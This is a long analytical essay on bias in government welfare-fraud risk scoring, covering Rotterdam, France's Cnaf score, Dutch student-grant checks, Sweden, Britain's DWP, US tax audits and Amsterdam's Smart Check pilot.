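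Lighthouse repeated its tests on synthetic data, artificial records with similar statistical patterns, and most results held. But without adjusting for other characteristics, men were slightly more likely than women to be flagged in the synthetic data, while women were more likely to be flagged in the real data. During the negotiations, Rotterdam had at one point offered to create synthetic training data instead of releasing its own model. An auditor who accepted might have wrongly reported that men were flagged more often. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated outside audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other health insurance coverage, and found that removing detail from individual records or anonymising them could make estimates of group differences unreliable.

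### Accuracy and the city's reply

Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate at predicting fraud than random selection. If that refers to the hit rate, about 32 of every 100 checks guided by the model would have found a breach, compared with 21 of every 100 random checks. That is a much smaller gain than the British department reported for its advances model. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the curve showing how many breaches Rotterdam's model caught at each rate of false positives, called its performance "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh if the city's figure is right, but the gain is still a weak justification for collecting 315 facts about each recipient.

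In its white paper on the project, Accenture had promised in large letters that the technology would lead to "unbiased citizen outcomes". Richard Moti, the alderman responsible for welfare, told Dutch public television that there was no bias in the model's inputs or outputs. The code contained a script to check whether people of a certain sex, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the high scorers, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

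By the time Lighthouse published, Rotterdam had changed its position. It accepted the overall findings and said it had reached similar conclusions from its own tests. It had changed the choice of variables four times, then suspended the model in 2021 because it could not remove the bias. (Van Schie and colleagues write in their abstract that the city ended the scoring in 2023 after the Lighthouse report, but their table gives 2021.) Rotterdam also conceded that the Dutch language variables were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background, but pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands have poor literacy too. It said that no such model could be entirely free of bias and that it was working on a replacement. Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model and tested it on real applications.

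### What a score cannot reveal

Changing one trait at a time shows how a model responds to that trait. In Rotterdam, this test showed that the city's software ranked a woman as a higher fraud risk than a man whose file was otherwise identical. The finding holds regardless of who commits more fraud or how the city chose its training cases.

Lighthouse's analysis does not show that women broke the rules less often than their scores implied. Lighthouse never obtained the "fraud" and "no fraud" labels, so it could not compare hit rates or false positives for men and women. It also did not know which people in the training data the city had chosen at random, and their results would have been the best guide to the true breach rates.

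The test also does not show whom the city actually checked. The training data contained past investigations, not the full list of recipients that the model later ranked, and Lighthouse tested the model used in 2020 and 2021. About 70% of its variables had also been in the 2017-18 version, so the earlier models may have behaved similarly. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, high scores led to investigations of thousands of recipients from 2018 onwards, and hundreds lost their benefits. These figures are not broken down by group. The reporters had trouble establishing whether the model had selected any particular person, and asked recipients to request their own scores and data under the GDPR.

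### The French formula

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, has campaigned against Caf's risk score in a coalition with other organisations. Its *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) lists low income, unemployment, and receipt of minimum income or disability benefits among the circumstances that raise a score. The code supporting the coalition's original complaint did not come from the model then in use, which dated from 2018. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a brief the coalition filed in February, Cnaf had still not released the 2018 version.

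On 15 January 2026, Cnaf published the version that Caf has used since that month. Because it is a logistic regression, anyone can repeat the Rotterdam experiment on it by hand. Having a child over 19 multiplies a household's estimated odds of a large overpayment by 2.1, whatever else is in the file. That raises a 10% chance to 19% and a 30% chance to 47%. Until about 2027, Caf is combining two formulas in the complete score, one with 17 variables for the months before income declarations came pre-filled and one with 11 for the months since.

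Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) describes the new model as designed to reduce bias. Besides nationality, sex and address, the agency excluded data on recipients' behaviour, such as how often they log in or contact the office, and the results of earlier checks and disputes. Rotterdam had used several variables of this kind.

The Rotterdam results for parents showed that leaving out a sensitive variable does not remove its influence, and an internal Cnaf study suggests the same for France. The agency's statisticians scored all recipients for 2024 with the old model and the new one, and compared the highest-scoring 5% of households with the rest of the population. By the coalition's account, both models over-represented recipients of the wage top-up, minimum income, housing benefit, the allowance for parents raising a child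 without the other parent's support, and the allowance for families with a disabled child. The published list of variables includes neither of the last two allowances, but it does include a household's total benefits, towards which both presumably count.

This study uses the whole population instead of past cases, so it fills a gap that Lighthouse could not, but it still covers scores rather than checks. According to the coalition's brief, Caf made about 254,000 checks on the basis of the score in 2021, equivalent to 1.9% of households, and the coalition argues that almost all of these must have fallen within the top 5%. A working group of Cnaf's ethics committee noted that inspectors check nearly every file in the top 1%. The coalition's inference is therefore reasonable, but groups that are over-represented in the top 5% may not be over-represented to the same degree among those checked.

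### Cnaf's defence and the Conseil d'État

In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul Cnaf's refusal to abandon the score. In October 2025, the Défenseur des droits, the French ombudsman, sent the court an opinion that, according to La Quadrature, confirmed the discrimination. Ten more organisations, including trade unions and European digital rights groups, joined the case in January 2026.

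Cnaf told the court that its own study was neither reliable nor significant as proof of indirect discrimination. This objection is surprising because the study covered every recipient and so had no sampling error. Cnaf also argued that targeting bears more on low-income households than on richer ones "by construction", though less on households with no income at all, and that random checks or checks on the largest payments would shift the burden to other people. The coalition treats the point about low-income households as an admission. Cnaf has at least admitted the effect, so the dispute over indirect discrimination is now mostly about justification.

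The parties disagree more sharply about direct discrimination. Cnaf says its variables are facts it needs anyway to calculate benefits. The coalition replies that using a fact to calculate what someone is owed treats nobody worse, but using it to raise a score exposes that person to a check. La Quadrature du Net and its partners also argue in an earlier brief that targeting single-parent families is direct discrimination by sex. The coalition's distinction between calculating and checking is persuasive, and it undermines Cnaf's rule of thumb that a variable is acceptable if a benefit rule depends on it. The agency's own advisers were uneasy too. In notes that Cnaf published, the working group pointed out that the Council of Europe has urged governments since 2017 to give up such targeting, and warned that a debate about random checks would be hard to avoid.

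The new model complicated the case because the coalition had challenged the old one. The coalition now argues, as a fallback, that the change of model itself made Cnaf's refusal unlawful, which would let the court rule on the formula in use today. It also wants the court to refer the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union. La Quadrature expected a hearing in spring 2026, but the Conseil d'État appears not to have ruled on the score by late 2026.

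The score prompted only 6.5% of French checks in 2024, even without counting automatic corrections. Others follow from inconsistencies in a file or reports by third parties, including the police. La Quadrature du Net (2026) announced a separate lawsuit in November over the information-sharing agreements behind several thousand checks a year that the police request. The group says that a suspicion is enough to trigger a check and that the practice particularly targets young people from ethnic minorities and residents of poor neighbourhoods. Recipients cannot learn anything about these police-requested checks from the score's formula, even if it is published.

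## What statistics on who gets checked show

A risk score affects a recipient only if it leads to a check. Selection rates measure how often people are checked, and hit rates measure how often those checks find a violation. Calculating either rate for a group requires knowing who belongs to it. Researchers, journalists and agencies have calculated such rates by group for student grants in the Netherlands, a parental benefit in Sweden, benefit advances in Britain and income tax in the United States.

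### Dutch student grants

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant than those who live at home. Between 2012 and 2023 the student finance agency, DUO, searched for students who claimed the larger grant without having moved out. It gave every recipient a score from 0 to 180 based on their type of education, their age, and the distance between their registered address and their parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and students registered close to their parents generally scored higher. An official then worked down a regional list from the highest score and chose students for a home visit by an outside firm. If DUO concluded from the visit that a student did not live at the address, it demanded repayment and could add a fine.

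People designed this profile without using machine learning. *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a study DUO commissioned from the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, traced it to a pilot project and a series of workshops around 2010. The participants relied on experience and common sense, and DUO then set the weights using data on 934 students. It kept no record of how it had put together the control group for setting the weights. In 2019, prompted by the childcare benefits affair, DUO examined whether the profile discriminated directly and concluded that it did not. Nobody seems to have asked about indirect discrimination, although the criteria had been public since 2012.

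Lawyers raised the suspicion. In June 2023 journalists reported that 367 of 376 students whom lawyers had represented in these cases had a migration background. The figure was striking but weak evidence, since students who hire a lawyer may differ from those who just pay. The minister suspended the profile and told DUO to use random checks while researchers investigated.

Better figures came in May 2024, when the national statistics office linked DUO's files to its own data on where students and their parents were born. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) follows the students who held the grant on 1 February 2014 through each stage. A non-European background means the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe.

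| Stage (2014) | Students | Share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Rated high-risk by the profile | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Selected for a home visit | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visited, no breach found | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Visited, breach found | 1,240 | 86.3% |

DUO selected about 3.2% of students with a non-European background and about 0.5% of students of Dutch origin, a ratio of 6.2. Students with a non-European background were also 3.0 times as likely to receive a visit that found nothing.

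The profile accounts for only part of this. It rated students with a non-European background as high-risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin, mainly because two of its criteria, type of education and distance from parents, were proxies for background. In the lowest levels of vocational education, 63.3% of grant holders had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% at universities. The share was over 40% among students living within a kilometre of their parents and 11.1% among those more than 50 kilometres away. Age partly offset these effects, because students with a non-European background tended to be older and the profile gave older students fewer points.

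The officials who chose from the lists widened the gap. Among students whom the profile had rated high-risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to get a visit as those of Dutch origin. In 2019, the profile put students with a non-European background in the high-risk categories slightly less often than students of Dutch origin, partly because it gave no risk rating to students whose parents' address was unknown, many of whom were born outside Europe. Officials still selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often.

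Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but this is only limited reassurance because it did not investigate how the gap at this stage arose. The lists showed officials each student's name. Their instructions excluded student houses from visits and drew attention to students registered with relatives or in crowded homes. Students' distance from their parents probably also counted twice, because officials considered it after the risk score had already included it. In 2014, students registered within a kilometre of their parents had scores 3.0 times the average, but their chance of a visit was 6.8 times the average.

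### Random samples and the missing base rates

A selection rate six times as high does not prove that a system is wrong. If one group broke the rules six times as often, an agency that checked every file with equal care might end up with the same ratio. Whether the law would accept the disparity depends on the justification, and to justify it an agency has to know how common breaches are in each group and whether its criteria help to find them.

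Random checks make it possible to answer both questions, because they do not depend on earlier suspicions. DUO visited a random sample of 387 students in 2014 and another of 293 in 2017, and found breaches in 3.6% and 3.8% of cases. Visits chosen with the profile and by officials found breaches in 38.9% of cases in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019, according to Algorithm Audit. The later addendum, which counts a differently defined group of students, implies 44% for 2014. By either count, the whole process found breaches at about ten times the rate of random checks, a far larger improvement than Rotterdam or the British department achieved.

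The criteria did much worse when the researchers tested them one by one on the random samples. Differences by age were not significant, and differences by type of education were significant in 2014 but not in 2017. Only distance had consistent support, and only for some distances. It is therefore unclear how much of the high hit rate came from the profile and how much from the officials' desk research.

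The samples were also too small to compare the groups. If the 2014 sample resembled the grant holders as a whole, it included about 85 students with a non-European background, and at the average breach rate about three of them would have broken the rules. Three out of 85 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between less than 1% and about 10%. Distinguishing a rate of 3% from one of 6% with the usual statistical confidence would take roughly 750 students in each group. DUO arranged over 2,800 visits in 2014, so it could have checked that many, but it drew its samples to measure how effective its checks were and how much money was still at risk, and did not consider bias.

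If breach rates had been equal across the groups, at 3.6%, about 1,970 students with a non-European background would have broken the rules, and DUO would have caught more than half of them by visiting 3.2% of the group. Such a crude profile seems unlikely to have been that accurate, even with officials' help. It seems more likely that breaches were more common in this group, or that inspectors judged its members more strictly. The available data are not enough to separate these explanations, and Algorithm Audit could not examine whether the visits themselves were biased. Students' objections to DUO's decisions succeeded equally often whatever their origin, but this covers only students who objected.

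### Why hit rates can mislead

The counts for 2014 imply that about 60% of visits to students with a non-European background found a breach, compared with about 17% of visits to everyone else. One common test for discrimination compares these hit rates. If officials needed less suspicion to check one group, they would check more honest people in it, and its hit rate would be lower. The rate for students with a non-European background was much higher, so this test would not indicate discrimination against them, and the result might even suggest that DUO should have visited more of them.

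The test can fail because a hit rate is an average over everyone checked, while unequal treatment depends on the lowest risk at which officials will check someone. Suppose an agency checks people in group A only if their risk is at least 20%, and the 200 people it checks each have a risk of 25%. It finds 50 breaches, a hit rate of 25%. In group B it checks anyone whose risk is at least 10%, which means 100 people with a risk of 10% and 100 with a risk of 90%. It finds 100 breaches, a hit rate of 50%. B has the higher hit rate even though the agency has been harsher on B.

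Hit rates also don't measure the burden on people who did nothing wrong. If an agency checks a large share of a group, honest people in that group may face a much greater risk of a visit than honest people elsewhere, even when the group's hit rate is high. This happened at DUO. The ratio of 3.0 compares fruitless visits per student in each group, rather than per honest student, but that makes little difference when only a few per cent break the rules.

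### Measuring a disparity without ethnicity data

DUO had no data on its students' migration background, so it could not have calculated any of these ratios on its own. The ministry's first outside investigators, the consultants PwC, also lacked this data, so they used the share of residents with a migration background in each student's neighbourhood, as the education minister explained in answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. PwC concluded that students in neighbourhoods with a high share had probably received more checks than the profile alone would justify. Based on that finding, the government apologised for indirect discrimination on 1 March 2024.

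Neighbourhood averages are an imprecise measure of a student's origin. A student of Dutch origin in a mixed district counts partly as a migrant, and a student with Moroccan parents in a mostly white village hardly counts as one. This usually makes a disparity look smaller than it is. Algorithm Audit had thought the method too unreliable to use and waited for the statistics office. When the results came out in May, the ministry accepted that the bias looked stronger than PwC's work had suggested.

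The statistics office's procedure is a good model for other agencies. DUO sent its files to the office, which linked them to the population data it already held and released only group totals, rounded to the nearest ten and omitting groups of ten people or fewer. Algorithm Audit received figures for 1,401 groups of students, enough to examine each criterion and each stage, and DUO never learned the origin of any particular student.

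Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tested a method for auditors who cannot get such figures. Their software starts with all students in one group and repeatedly splits the group in which the chosen measure of bias varies most. Here the measure was whether the profile had rated a student high-risk. The software then checks on a separate part of the data whether the most unusual group really differs from the rest, because a program that searches many groups will always find one that looks unusual.

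The group with the most high-risk ratings contained more vocational students, more students living near their parents, and relatively many aged 15–18 or 25–50. The official statistics had already shown that these groups were at a disadvantage. The profile itself gave extra points to vocational students and those living near their parents, so the software's results mostly reflected a rule that was already known. The statistics office's data were needed to show that this rule disadvantaged students with a non-European background. Holstege and colleagues describe the tool as a starting point for experts' judgement, which seems right.

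### The Dutch government pays students back

In October 2024 a court in Overijssel ruled that DUO could not use the evidence from one student's home visit because the selection had been discriminatory. About 80 other cases were pending, and the minister expected to lose them too. In the Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2024), a letter to parliament dated 11 November, he announced that DUO would cancel every fine and repayment demand resulting from the old selection process between 2012 and June 2023. He expected this to affect about 10,000 students and cost over €47 million, plus implementation costs. He admitted that students who had deliberately cheated would also get their money back, because the evidence against them was equally unlawful.

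According to the Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2026), a letter of 2 April, DUO selected almost 25,000 students for visits between 2012 and 2023. About 12,000 received a visit but no penalty, and DUO will offer them €500 each in damages. The roughly 10,000 who received a penalty can choose between €2,000 plus interest and an individual assessment of their losses. The government expects the damages scheme to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to run until 2030. While it designs a new procedure, DUO checks students at random instead of using the profile, and does not check some vulnerable students at all.

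### Sweden's parental benefit

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, used a trained model to flag suspicious claims for a benefit paid to parents who stay home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet obtained an unpublished dataset on thousands of flagged applicants. Eight academic experts supported their analysis, and the journalists published the code and data.

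They reported in November 2024 that the model over-selected women, migrants, people on low incomes and people without a university degree. Lighthouse Reports also found that applicants from these groups who had done nothing wrong were more likely to be flagged. According to Computer Weekly, the model was largely ineffective at finding men and rich people who had committed benefit fraud.

These findings are consistent with each other, since a model that gives women higher scores will flag more honest women and overlook more dishonest men. A difference in base rates could also produce this pattern, but that would at most excuse the disparity. The Swedish parents whom the model wrongly flagged still had to wait for money, and Lighthouse interviewed some who could not afford basic essentials.

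Amnesty International (2024), which had reviewed the journalists' methods, called on the agency to stop using the system immediately. The Swedish data protection authority intervened from June 2025, and the agency has since suspended the model. Journalists' reporting thus led to the end of both the Dutch and Swedish systems, although official statistics on the people selected existed only for the Dutch one.

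### Britain's model for benefit advances

The British Department for Work and Pensions measured the fairness of the model it uses to score requests for advances on Universal Credit. Its internal analysis of February 2024 showed a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis under freedom of information law, and the Guardian reported on it that December.

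The department did not disclose which ages or nationalities the model referred too often, so outsiders could not judge how large the problem was. It had not yet analysed race, sex, religion or several other protected characteristics. Yet in the summer of 2024 it had told the public that the model raised no immediate concerns about discrimination, noting that an official always makes the final decision. The official's review gives some protection against a wrongful refusal, but not against the extra demands and delay that follow a referral, which fall more often on the groups the model refers too often.

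Part of the obstacle was missing data. The National Audit Office had reported in 2023 that the department could do only limited testing for unfair effects, partly because claimants do not always answer its optional questions about their background. Those who answer may differ from those who don't, which could bias any comparison by ethnicity. Britain is otherwise better placed than the Netherlands was, because the department already has a random control group for this model. If the control group is large enough, its results could show how often claimants in each demographic group break the rules and whether the model overstates the risk for some groups.

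### American tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not ask taxpayers their race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), by Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, nonetheless estimated how audit rates differ between black taxpayers and others, using about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits for the 2014 tax year.

The researchers first estimated the probability that each taxpayer was black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. Suppose half of the people with a certain surname are black, so the odds are 1 to 1. If a black American is four times as likely as another American to live in that taxpayer's neighbourhood, the odds rise to 4 to 1. If the first name is also twice as common among black Americans, the odds rise to 8 to 1, which is a probability of 89%. The calculation assumes that, within each racial group, names and neighbourhoods are unrelated.

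The researchers had to turn these probabilities into audit rates for each group. One way is to count a taxpayer with an 89% probability of being black as 0.89 of a black taxpayer and 0.11 of a non-black one. This mixes the two groups and tends to understate the gap. Another is to fit a straight line through audit rates at different probabilities and read off its values at 0% and 100%, which may overstate the gap. The researchers set out conditions under which the true gap lies between the two estimates, and checked the approach using voter records from North Carolina, where voters state their race. They concluded that the IRS audited black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of others.

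Errors in the estimated probabilities may still be related to the outcome. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) proposes a correction that assumes surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, place of residence and other known characteristics. The paper applies it to tax returns to estimate which racial groups benefit from the mortgage interest deduction. The assumption might be harder to defend where officials can see names, as they could at DUO.

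Most of the audit gap arose among people claiming the earned income tax credit, a payment for low-paid workers. Black claimants were much more likely to be audited than other claimants, so the large number of audits of this credit does not explain the whole disparity. The IRS did not know taxpayers' race, so it could not have selected people by race.

To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues used the IRS's random audits. Because these recorded the unreported tax of everyone in the sample, the researchers could test different selection rules on the same people. A rule that selected the claimants who had underreported the most tax would not have selected black taxpayers at a higher rate than others. The disparity grew when the rule was designed to avoid audits that found nothing, or to find wrongly claimed credits instead of all unreported tax. Limiting the number of complicated returns audited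 had a similar effect.

Black and colleagues found that the first of these aims caused the same kind of shift by income, though it seems fair because it spares honest people an audit. They also point to cost. The IRS handles most audits of this credit by mail, often before paying the refund, which some families need for rent or car repairs. Between 2010 and 2019, budget cuts reduced the staff for in-person audits, which are mostly of richer people, by 25–40%, and the staff for mail audits by 15%. The audit rate for people earning $1 million to $5 million fell from about 8% in 2010 to 2.2% in 2016.

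Changing what the model predicts is therefore a more promising remedy than adjusting its results afterwards. Black and colleagues found that standard techniques for equalising error rates between income groups sharply reduced revenue. Requiring that audit rates never fall as income rises reduced revenue only modestly, but still raised less than predicting the amount of unreported tax.

The American evidence on causes is stronger than the Dutch evidence, largely because it comes from a bigger random sample, about 72,000 audits over five years against DUO's 680 visits. It is weaker on race, which the researchers had to estimate, whereas the Dutch statistics office had records of birthplace. In May 2023 the head of the IRS, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's own initial findings supported the conclusion that black taxpayers may be audited at higher rates than their share of the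 population would predict. Later that year he announced a substantial cut in mail audits of people claiming the credit.

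## A live trial of a model designed to be fair: Amsterdam

Rotterdam and DUO used risk scores for years before anyone worked out how much the scores disadvantaged migrants, but Amsterdam tried to find out beforehand. In 2019 its welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model to flag social assistance applications that needed a closer look. The department tested the model for bias, altered it and ran it on real applications in 2023. It also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do before they automate a task.

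The city let journalists examine the model. European data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests on the real data and sent back totals, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes. Outsiders therefore have to trust the city's totals. The journalists saw no sign of tampering, though the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

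### Fewer investigations and fewer debts

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each application for social assistance and sends doubtful ones to investigators. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The Smart Check model was meant to take over the caseworker's first reading. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and reject a larger share of those it investigated.

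The city also hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. If officials catch an error before the first payment, the applicant has nothing to repay. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the project's purpose as preventing such debts rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

A high score did not lead directly to a refusal. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register of government algorithms, describes three further steps. An enforcement officer checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second officer investigated it, and an official from another department decided on the benefit.

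### The model and its training cases

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine. Like Rotterdam's model, it learned from past cases by building many small decision trees. But it calculated a separate contribution from each input and added them up, so an official could see how far each fact had raised or lowered a score. Its 15 inputs included earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file, while Rotterdam's model had 315 inputs. The designers left out sex, nationality, age and postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went forward for investigation.

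The department trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of them "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical account of the journalists' tests, reports that the city admitted the label was open to subjective interpretation. The model could therefore learn any prejudice in the staff's judgements.

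### Choosing a measure of fairness

The city had to decide what counted as equal treatment. For the original model, Lighthouse compared applicants with and without Dutch citizenship on four measures.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
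| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on all four measures except the third, on which it disadvantaged Dutch citizens because flags on them were more often mistaken. This pattern arose partly because staff had judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in these data to be worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones.

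Amsterdam chose the second measure, reasoning that an unnecessary investigation does harm and that each group should bear an equal share of that harm. The measure is also practical because an agency can calculate it by checking only the applications it flagged, while the fourth measure requires knowing how many unflagged applications were in order. But the second measure can understate the burden on an individual. Among applicants whose papers were in order, non-Dutch applicants were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as Dutch ones, while the city's measure put the ratio at only 1.3.

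None of these measures is a legal test. Amsterdam published a handbook on fairness in 2022, but *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a Dutch research report, notes that lawyers and data scientists are often still unsure how far such calculations match discrimination law.

### The recipients' objections

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory body of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, did not. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. Its criticism persuaded them to use fewer variables and to drop age, but the council stopped cooperating after six months.

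In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. It argued that scoring every application was disproportionate because only about 3% were fraudulent. That figure leaves out mistakes, which the model also looked for, but a city that wants to spare people needless investigations should be able to explain why every applicant needs a score. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) later called the council's input valuable, although the council's main advice had been to end the experiment.

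Other benefit recipients may share this distrust. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) reports surveys of over 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, who chose between a slow benefits decision by an official and a faster one by AI with a 5 to 30% higher risk of wrongful refusal. Recipients were less willing than others to accept the AI. Non-recipients overestimated how far recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Smart Check did not decide on benefits, so these findings apply to it only loosely.

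### The first bias test and the correction

In 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Staff then reinvestigated the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

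The city's caseworkers showed the opposite pattern. They were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, although their overall bias was smaller than the model's.

The data scientists tried to correct the model by reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 people with a Western nationality and 1,000 with a non-Western one, and staff had judged 400 of the first group and 600 of the second to be worth investigating. A common version of reweighting counts each of the 400 Western cases worth investigating as 1.25 cases and each of the other 600 as 0.83. In the non-Western group, each of the 600 cases worth investigating counts as 0.83 and each of the other 400 as 1.25. Both groups then have a rate of 50%, which makes the algorithm much less likely to give weight to a fact just because it is common among non-Western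 nationals. The city needed applicants' nationality to set the weights, but the finished model did not use it to score anyone.

The method treats the whole gap in the past results as bias. If the applications of non-Western nationals did contain more errors, a model trained this way will underestimate their risk. Amsterdam had no random sample of applications that could have shown how much of the gap was real.

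The correction worked by the city's own measure, as the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western nationals. It was still more likely to wrongly flag men, because the city had corrected only for nationality. The gap in the share of flags that were mistaken grew substantially, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

Lighthouse says such trade-offs are mathematically guaranteed, so that reducing one bias always increases another. The proofs by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues show only that the gaps cannot all close when base rates differ. A model can still narrow several at once. For example, the original model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants, and flagging fewer of those whose papers were in order would have reduced the gap on the first, second and fourth measures.

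The city's internal tests found the model 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city wrote in its register entry that the model was better than staff at judging which applications to investigate and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, wrote to officials that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unequal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The objection is sound, and each added trait makes it harder to answer because the groups get smaller and the estimates less reliable.

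### The pilot

The live trial took place in 2023, from April to July according to the register and between June and August according to Lighthouse. Members of the city council had learned of the project only in March. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

Smart Check flagged more applications for investigation than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer. At their usual rate of about 7%, caseworkers would have flagged about 110 of the 1,600 applications in the trial. Smart Check's hit rate was almost the same as theirs, so the city investigated more people without getting better at choosing them.

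The bias had also changed direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. The journalists also found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a bias the city had not tested for.

The comparison with caseworkers is weaker than it looks. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person was to review each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the first human reading, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. The register entry supports Lighthouse's account, since it describes staff reviewing an application after the model has labelled it. If Lighthouse is right, the city compared the model's results with caseworkers' results on other applications at another time.

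### Why the bias changed direction

The trial produced too many investigations because the cut-off suited the training data, in which more than half of the cases were worth investigating. Far fewer of the live applications were, so the cut-off was too low for real use, though the city could have raised it.

The change in bias is harder to explain, but something other than the weights must have changed. Reweighting is the obvious explanation for nationality because it deliberately lowered the scores of non-Western applicants relative to others, but the city had tested the reweighted model before the pilot and found almost equal results. The city had made no correction for sex, and the same model wrongly flagged more men in the test and more women in the pilot.

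The cause may have been a change in the applicants. Suppose a model flags 20% of Dutch and 20% of non-Dutch applicants, and half of the flags in each group are mistaken. The model then wrongly flags 10% of each group. If it still flags 20% of each group, but mistakes rise to 60% of flags among Dutch applicants and fall to 40% among the others, it wrongly flags 12% of Dutch applicants and 8% of the others, although the model hasn't changed. A different mix of applications from one season to the next could have this effect.

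The staff who judged the flags may also have affected the results. A flag counted as wrong if they decided that the application needed no investigation. If they found fault more readily with migrants' papers, they would have recorded fewer wrong flags for migrants, and the figures would have shown a bias against Dutch nationals. The same doubt applies to the city's finding that its caseworkers were biased against Dutch nationals.

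The gap could also be due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, a 22% gap would be clearly larger than chance only if the model had wrongly flagged about 315 people, a fifth of all applicants. With many fewer wrong flags, a model that treated men and women alike could easily produce a gap of that size.

### The decision to stop

Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, wanted about another 12 months to test and refine the model. He conceded that the city could not "definitely" say that it was not discriminating. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. He later explained that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with an enormous bias. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

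### One failed model or a failed idea

In de Zwart's view, the city did everything that advocates of responsible AI recommend and still ended up with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) uses Smart Check to argue that fairness techniques at best spread the harm of profiling more evenly instead of removing it. The argument fits the measure Amsterdam chose, because a model that wrongly flagged a third of every group would have passed.

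Amnesty argues more broadly that no score of this kind can be valid, because nobody can reliably observe who is committing benefit fraud. Credit card companies can ask a customer whether a payment was genuine, but a benefits office may need years and a court ruling to distinguish fraud from a mistake. Smart Check avoided part of this problem by looking for applications worth investigating, whether or not the applicant meant to deceive. But staff disagreed about what "worth investigating" meant, so the model's target was still unreliable.

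Amnesty International also says it knows of no public evaluation that reports high predictive performance for a system that detects benefit fraud. DUO's selection process found breaches at about ten times the rate of random checks, but much of that difference may be due to the officials' own research.

The other reading is that Amsterdam learned only that this model, with this cut-off, did not work over a few months. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that stopping was also a choice, one that returned applicants to a process the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias nobody at the city had systematically tried to correct. Weeks before the pilot ended, the city's executive had similarly argued in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie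 op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a reply to the local audit office, that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm, and that a well-designed algorithm can reduce it.

Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agrees that the existing system discriminates and says the council has always said so. But she draws the opposite conclusion from Berkers and thinks the city should have spent its effort on the cost of living and the paperwork recipients face.

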